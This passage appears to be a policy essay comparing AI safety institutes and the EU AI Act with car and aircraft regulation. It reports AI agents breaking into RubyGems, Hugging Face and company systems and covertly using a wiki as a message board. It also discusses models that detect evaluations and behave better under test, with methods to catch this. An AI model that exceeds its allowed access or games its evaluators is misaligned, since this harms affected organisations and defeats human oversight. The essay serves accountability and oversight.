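An authority that has already judged a product has little reason to keep looking for faults, and it depends on the company for information. Outsiders have no earlier judgment to defend, and American researchers needed only portable equipment and three cars to expose Volkswagen. Testing a chatbot is cheaper because anyone with an account can do it.

A recent incident fits this pattern well. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that researchers made the attack public in September.

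But developers themselves have disclosed other serious incidents. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be within the scope of the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Volkswagen, by contrast, gave regulators false explanations for more than a year.

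The developers' disclosures were not always prompt or complete. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Cornelißen cites a report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

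Institutes have also found faults before release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute discovered more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before launch. As predicted, a foreign authority corrected an American product. But the American institute got past the safeguards of an Anthropic model in 2024, which is evidence against the prediction because Anthropic is also American.

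The public record probably overstates how often outsiders find faults first. A researcher who finds a fault usually wants to publish it, while an institute may report it privately and never make it public. The prediction also needs amending, because a developer that watches its own models closely may find a fault before outside researchers or the institute do.

### Developers decide what the institute sees

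Volkswagen supplied the cars for its own approval tests, and Boeing decided how to describe MCAS to the FAA. AI institutes are in a similar position because they have no right to demand a model. By May 2024, three of the four leading developers had failed to meet the British institute's request for pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Access has improved since then, but developers still control it. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch and sometimes have only days to test it. CAISI and the British institute have had deeper access than most, including to versions with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had much more to work with than the developer's interface, some confidential documents, the model's written reasoning and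 a single staff interview.

The paper also ranks audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as unachievable for now. A developer that set out to deceive its evaluators, as Volkswagen did, might therefore succeed even against today's best testing.

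The version of a model that a developer submits for testing may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama-4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena is not a government institute, and Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but the same could happen in an official test. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of such a "bait-and-switch" a year earlier.

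Models can also mislead a tester without their developer's knowledge. Ferrara defines an AI defeat device by three features:

1. Some property of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
2. The model's behaviour depends on that property, and neither the model nor its developer discloses this.
3. The model scores better on the stated criterion in tests than in ordinary use.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test might refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing but only 90 percent in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this in emissions tests, but Ferrara argues that a model can learn to do it in training, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well with evaluators. A company required to disclose defeat devices could not disclose one that nobody there knew about.

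Models can often tell when somebody is testing them. In one study that Ferrara cites, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at this task, meaning that if it were shown one test and one ordinary conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. This establishes the first feature but not the other two. Ferrara acknowledges that the results of experiments on models that hide their behaviour depend on how researchers word the prompts.

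### Testing passes to the developer

The FAA delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing while the agency was short of engineers and Boeing was racing Airbus. AI institutes face more frequent releases and have small staffs, so the same pressures should lead them to delegate more testing to the companies.

But the institutes never had a legal duty to test models, so they had none to hand over. Developers have always done most of their own safety testing. Government testing has grown in absolute terms. The British institute has evaluated more than 30 models, and CAISI now has agreements with five American developers. A shift like the FAA's would show up in the institutes' share of all safety testing, but no institute appears to publish that figure.

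The White House accord is an early sign of delegation in the United States, because it relies on companies' own teams and hired auditors without expanding CAISI's work to match. Brundage and colleagues would also give much of the work to private auditors, partly because governments cannot match industry salaries. This would delegate the work to an outside company rather than to the developer itself.

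### Superiors soften experts' findings

A specialist can judge a design on technical grounds alone, but a senior official also has to deal with ministers, the company and the consequences of delay. FAA managers overruled their engineers on the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. The AI institutes don't decide whether a product may go on sale, so their superiors have fewer decisions to overrule. But the institutes' influence comes mainly from their reports, and an official who wants to protect a developer can delay, reword or withhold a report.

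The closest known example is the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing on leading models, which would suppress findings without changing them. The request for informal reports to a White House office gave officials a chance to soften findings, but nobody has shown that they took it.

We can infer little either way from this lack of evidence. Congress learned about the FAA's decisions only through a long investigation with access to internal records. No legislature has examined an AI institute in comparable detail. If CAISI kept its staff's original conclusions alongside the published ones, a later inquiry could compare them.

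### Foreign models get harsher or more public verdicts

CAISI's harsh report on DeepSeek and its silence on recent American models fit the prediction, since criticising a foreign company carries little risk for the home government and may help domestic developers win customers. But CAISI's fear of losing access to closed models could also explain the difference.

The method suggested earlier for measuring home bias would help separate these explanations. CAISI and the British institute could each rate the same American and Chinese models without seeing the other's results. Suppose CAISI rated the American models two points safer on a ten-point scale than the British institute did, but the two institutes gave the Chinese models the same ratings. If both had equal access to the models, the two-point difference would suggest home bias. The British ratings would be an imperfect benchmark, because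 Britain wants American investment.

### Other states need access, skill and a market

EASA and Transport Canada could insist on changes to the 737 MAX because they had test pilots, access to Boeing's data and airlines that wanted to buy the aircraft. Germany had the skill to test the Fiat 500X and a large market for it, but could not overturn Italy's approval. Most small countries lacked the engineers to challenge another regulator's approval.

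| | Access | Skill | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, sometimes before release | More than 30 models evaluated | Nearly 70 million people |
| European Union | A legal right to demand it since August 2026 | A 36-person evaluation unit, with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency | About 450 million people |
| A small country without an institute | Open-weight models and products on public sale | Few or no specialists | Too small to influence a developer |

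*The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, late 2025) counted eight national institutes and described Britain's as the only one with ample resources. The EU's enforcement team had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies, so the team had roughly one person per company.

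The British work on GPT-5 suggests that the prediction is too strict. Britain could not have kept the model off its market, but OpenAI still fixed the faults. It had good reasons to, since nobody wants to launch a product that helps make biological weapons, and the repairs apparently didn't prevent the launch. A dispute over a fault that cost billions to fix would show more clearly whether a state also needs the power to close its market.

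### Where the comparison fails

AI institutes don't grant licences, which makes some kinds of leniency less likely. An unfavourable finding doesn't automatically stop a sale, and an institute that later finds a fault doesn't have to admit that it wrongly approved the product. The KBA defended its clearance of Volkswagen's update in court for years. But the lack of a licence also makes leniency more likely, because an AI developer can stop cooperating and release its model anyway, whereas a carmaker could not sell cars without an approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing means little unless a regulator can block a release.

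More of the harm from AI may fall at home, which makes leniency less likely. American models have many American users, and a model that helps to attack computers can harm any country. In the earlier example, the carmaker's home country gained from leniency because only 20 percent of the harm fell there. If 60 percent did, leniency would cost residents €600 million, more than the €500 million cost of strictness. However, governments also expect AI to bring great wealth and military power. If they put the cost of strictness at €700 million, they would again prefer leniency.

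The lack of a settled standard makes leniency more likely and harder to prove. Volkswagen exceeded a fixed limit, and everyone could see by how much. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators use different scoring methods and often do not state what counts as a pass. An official can therefore choose a generous interpretation without breaking a rule, as the KBA did with thermal windows. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from an honest disagreement.

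Aviation's software rules can't simply fill the gap. Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that the rules for the most critical aircraft software require engineers to trace every requirement to specific code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can point to the part that implements a particular requirement. It may also answer the same question differently each time.

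Rapid change makes an institute more likely to rely on the developer. An aircraft design may stay in service for decades, but an AI company can alter its model or the surrounding software within weeks. An institute with little time has to trust the company's account of what changed. But a mistaken verdict also becomes outdated sooner, and an institute has less reason to defend its judgement of a model that the developer has already replaced.

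Aviation has a useful rule for changes to the tools that help certify aircraft software. According to Zietsman, who uses the rule to promote his own framework for AI documents, a tool keeps its qualification if nothing changes. If only its operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must qualify it again to the extent that the change affects the earlier result. An AI institute could likewise treat its findings as out of date after an update unless the developer showed that they still held.

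Governments are less likely to be lenient with a domestic developer after clashing with it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But in the first dispute the government wanted fewer restrictions, so hostility to a developer does not necessarily lead to stricter safety testing. Political favour may be a better predictor than nationality of how officials treat an American company. If so, the prediction about foreign models should also apply to domestic companies that have fallen out with the government.

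### Which parts of the car reform could carry over

#### Retesting outside the home state

The EU lets the Commission and other states retest cars that a home regulator has approved. Retesting would be easier with AI models, because testers in any country can query them if they have access.

A second institute should also vary its test conditions, as the EPA advised the Germans to do in 2015. Ferrara proposes changing one possible clue at a time, such as the format of the question, the apparent identity of the user or signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. A large change in behaviour would show that the clue matters, though the method misses clues the tester has not thought of.

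Such a comparison needs surprisingly few questions. Suppose a model complies with 1 percent of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 5 percent when it does not. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of requests needed in each condition is about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.01)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 280.

This assumes that the requests are independent. The hard part is writing 280 dangerous requests that the model does not distinguish from ordinary use.

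Keeping the questions secret would make it harder for developers to train for the test, but it may not always help. In a computer simulation by Dave and colleagues, secret questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. Real companies may respond differently, but this result is a reason to check secret tests against experience after release.

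#### Acting without the home state

EU countries can now ban or recall a car that another state approved. A country could block a chatbot service on its territory, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Countries whose institutes have no legal powers would need new laws to block a service. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for powers in Britain to demand access to models and block their release. In August 2025 it urged the government to bring AI into line with sectors such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

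#### Auditing the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modeled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could inspect the private auditors that developers hire under the White House accord. No public authority is currently required to inspect them.

Government institutes could let their foreign counterparts review a random sample of their unpublished evaluations under a confidentiality agreement. With only about eight institutes, each would soon be reviewing the same institutes that review it, so it would have the same reason to avoid criticizing them as Europe's car approval authorities have with each other. Adding reviewers from universities, or auditors who report to parliament, would reduce that problem.

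#### Separating payment from testing

European governments rejected a plan to stop carmakers paying technical services directly. A similar argument supports such a rule for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from the audit, roughly $25 million for each. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor.

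Changing how CAISI and the British institute are funded would do little for their independence, because taxpayers already fund them. They need developers to give them access to models, so a legal duty to provide that access would do more.

### Central supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the car reform. National authorities still approve cars, but the European Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. A French developer therefore does not answer to a French regulator for its duties on these models. Cornelißen sets out the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026.

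| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access. CAISI and the British institute lack these powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission may evaluate models before release, although a developer doesn't need its approval to launch one.

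The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. Smaller developers, including European ones, risk more in proportion to their size, which could make the Commission reluctant to impose the maximum on them.

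So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of faults that developers have not reported. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered how developers protect models from theft, how they monitor them after release and what access they give outside evaluators.

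By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

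*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission reached this stage four months after its powers began, which is fast compared with the KBA's three and a half years of inaction over Daimler's refrigerant. But asking and answering questions demands little of either side, and ordering a popular model off the market would be a much harder test of the Commission's willingness to act.

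The law may also limit what the Commission can do. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without it, the Commission would have much stronger powers than the KBA had before 2015 but would rely on developers' paperwork much as the KBA relied on carmakers'.

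### Mistral and the Commission's impartiality

Central supervision removes a French regulator's incentive to protect a French company, but the Commission may still favour European developers over foreign ones. The obvious test is Mistral, France's best-known AI developer. During the final negotiations on the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral also lobbied against strict rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

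The French government's position is what one would expect of a state with a national champion. President Emmanuel Macron also made the broader public argument that strict rules would leave Europe regulating technology invented elsewhere. The lobbying failed in its main aim, because the final Act imposed binding duties on general-purpose models and additional ones on those that pose systemic risks.

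It is not known whether France's influence now affects enforcement. When Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. Since then the Commission has publicly focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models caused the incidents it was asking about, so this focus isn't evidence of bias.

The Commission also has a reason to be lenient towards American companies. President Trump could respond to a large fine on an American developer with tariffs, as he threatened to do over Canada's slow approval of Gulfstream jets. French and American pressure could therefore push the Commission's decisions in opposite directions. If the Commission published which companies it questions, why it chose them and how it tests their models, outsiders could compare its treatment of Mistral with its treatment of foreign developers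 whose models pose similar risks.
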